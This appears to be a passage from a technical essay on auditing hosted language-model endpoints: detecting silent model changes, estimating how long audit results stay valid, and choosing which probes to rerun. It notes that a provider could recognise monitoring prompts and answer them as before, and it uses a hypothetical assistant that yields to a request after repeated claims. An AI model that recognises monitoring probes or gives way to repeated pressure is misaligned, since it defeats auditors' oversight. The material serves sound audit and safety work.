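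| Step | With log probabilities | With text only |
|---|---|---|
| find suitable prompts | no requests | under 1,500 requests for most endpoints |
| record the original model | 10 requests | 250 requests |
| check for a change | 10 requests | 15 requests |
| average AUROC on models that the researchers had altered | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The check sends each of five prompts three times, for 15 requests in total. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same token in all three samples of one prompt a quarter of the time. It does so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, so combining the prompts makes false alarms rare.

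A developer who already collects a model's replies can instead compare collections from different times. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes a standard statistical test for whether two such collections came from the same model, and suggests that developers could share their collections through community observatories.

These tests show that something changed, but not whether it matters for safety. New hardware can trigger an alarm just as a new model can. But a provider could alter a filter, a tool or the length of replies without affecting the first token, or recognise the monitoring prompts and keep answering them as before. Some changes affect only part of the traffic. Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. An auditor working at the time would have collected answers from two different systems in one table.

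### How long a result stays valid

An audit result expires when the model or anything around it changes in a way that affects the answers. The monitoring studies give some idea of how soon that happens. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to follow 189 endpoints for up to several months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the four providers they contacted gave details. Chauvin and colleagues also used border inputs to test 53 endpoints and found lasting changes in 8 of them within 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which a completely different model had replaced the original.

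If changes arrive at a constant average rate, these figures translate into the following chances that an endpoint stays the same:

| Endpoints | Changes per endpoint per year | Unchanged after 3 months | Unchanged after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 189 in the 2025 study | 0.86 | 81% | 42% |
| Fireworks, in the 2025 study | 2.2 | 58% | 11% |
| OpenAI, in the 2025 study | none seen; below 0.43 with 95% confidence | at least 90% | at least 65% |
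| all 53 in the 2026 study | about 2.4 | 55% | 9% |

The 2025 study counted only large shifts, so smaller updates may have been more common. A fixed expiry date for audit results would suit some providers much better than others. The auditor can instead run a brief check every hour or day and treat the audit result as provisionally valid until a check raises an alarm. For an agent with lasting memory, the result can expire even without an update, because after a month of work the agent may be in a state that the audit never reached.

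### Which probes to repeat

After an alarm, a good first step is to run each representative history through the tree of follow-up tests. For an automaton with 50 states, this takes between 286 and 1,274 queries, depending on the tree's shape. At ten seconds per query, that is between 48 minutes and three and a half hours, compared with six days for a new audit. For the updated assistant, three queries (ε, *a* and *aa*) are enough to reveal the change.

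If all the old answers still hold, the auditor knows the old states are still distinct, but the update may have added new ones. Suppose the new version still yields after two claims and now also yields after three ordinary messages. It passes every test in the tree and gives the old answer to all 11 original queries. The auditor has to extend the tests beyond the old table to find the new flaw. The W-method's suite for two extra states includes *bbb*, which would reveal it.

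She should also repeat every probe that once produced a violation, not only the one she reported. Suppose the provider moved the threshold from two claims to three because her report listed *aa* as the flaw. If she repeats only *aa*, the assistant refuses, and the flaw appears fixed. But her old table also records a yes for *aaa* and *aaaa*, and repeating those would show that the assistant still grants both.
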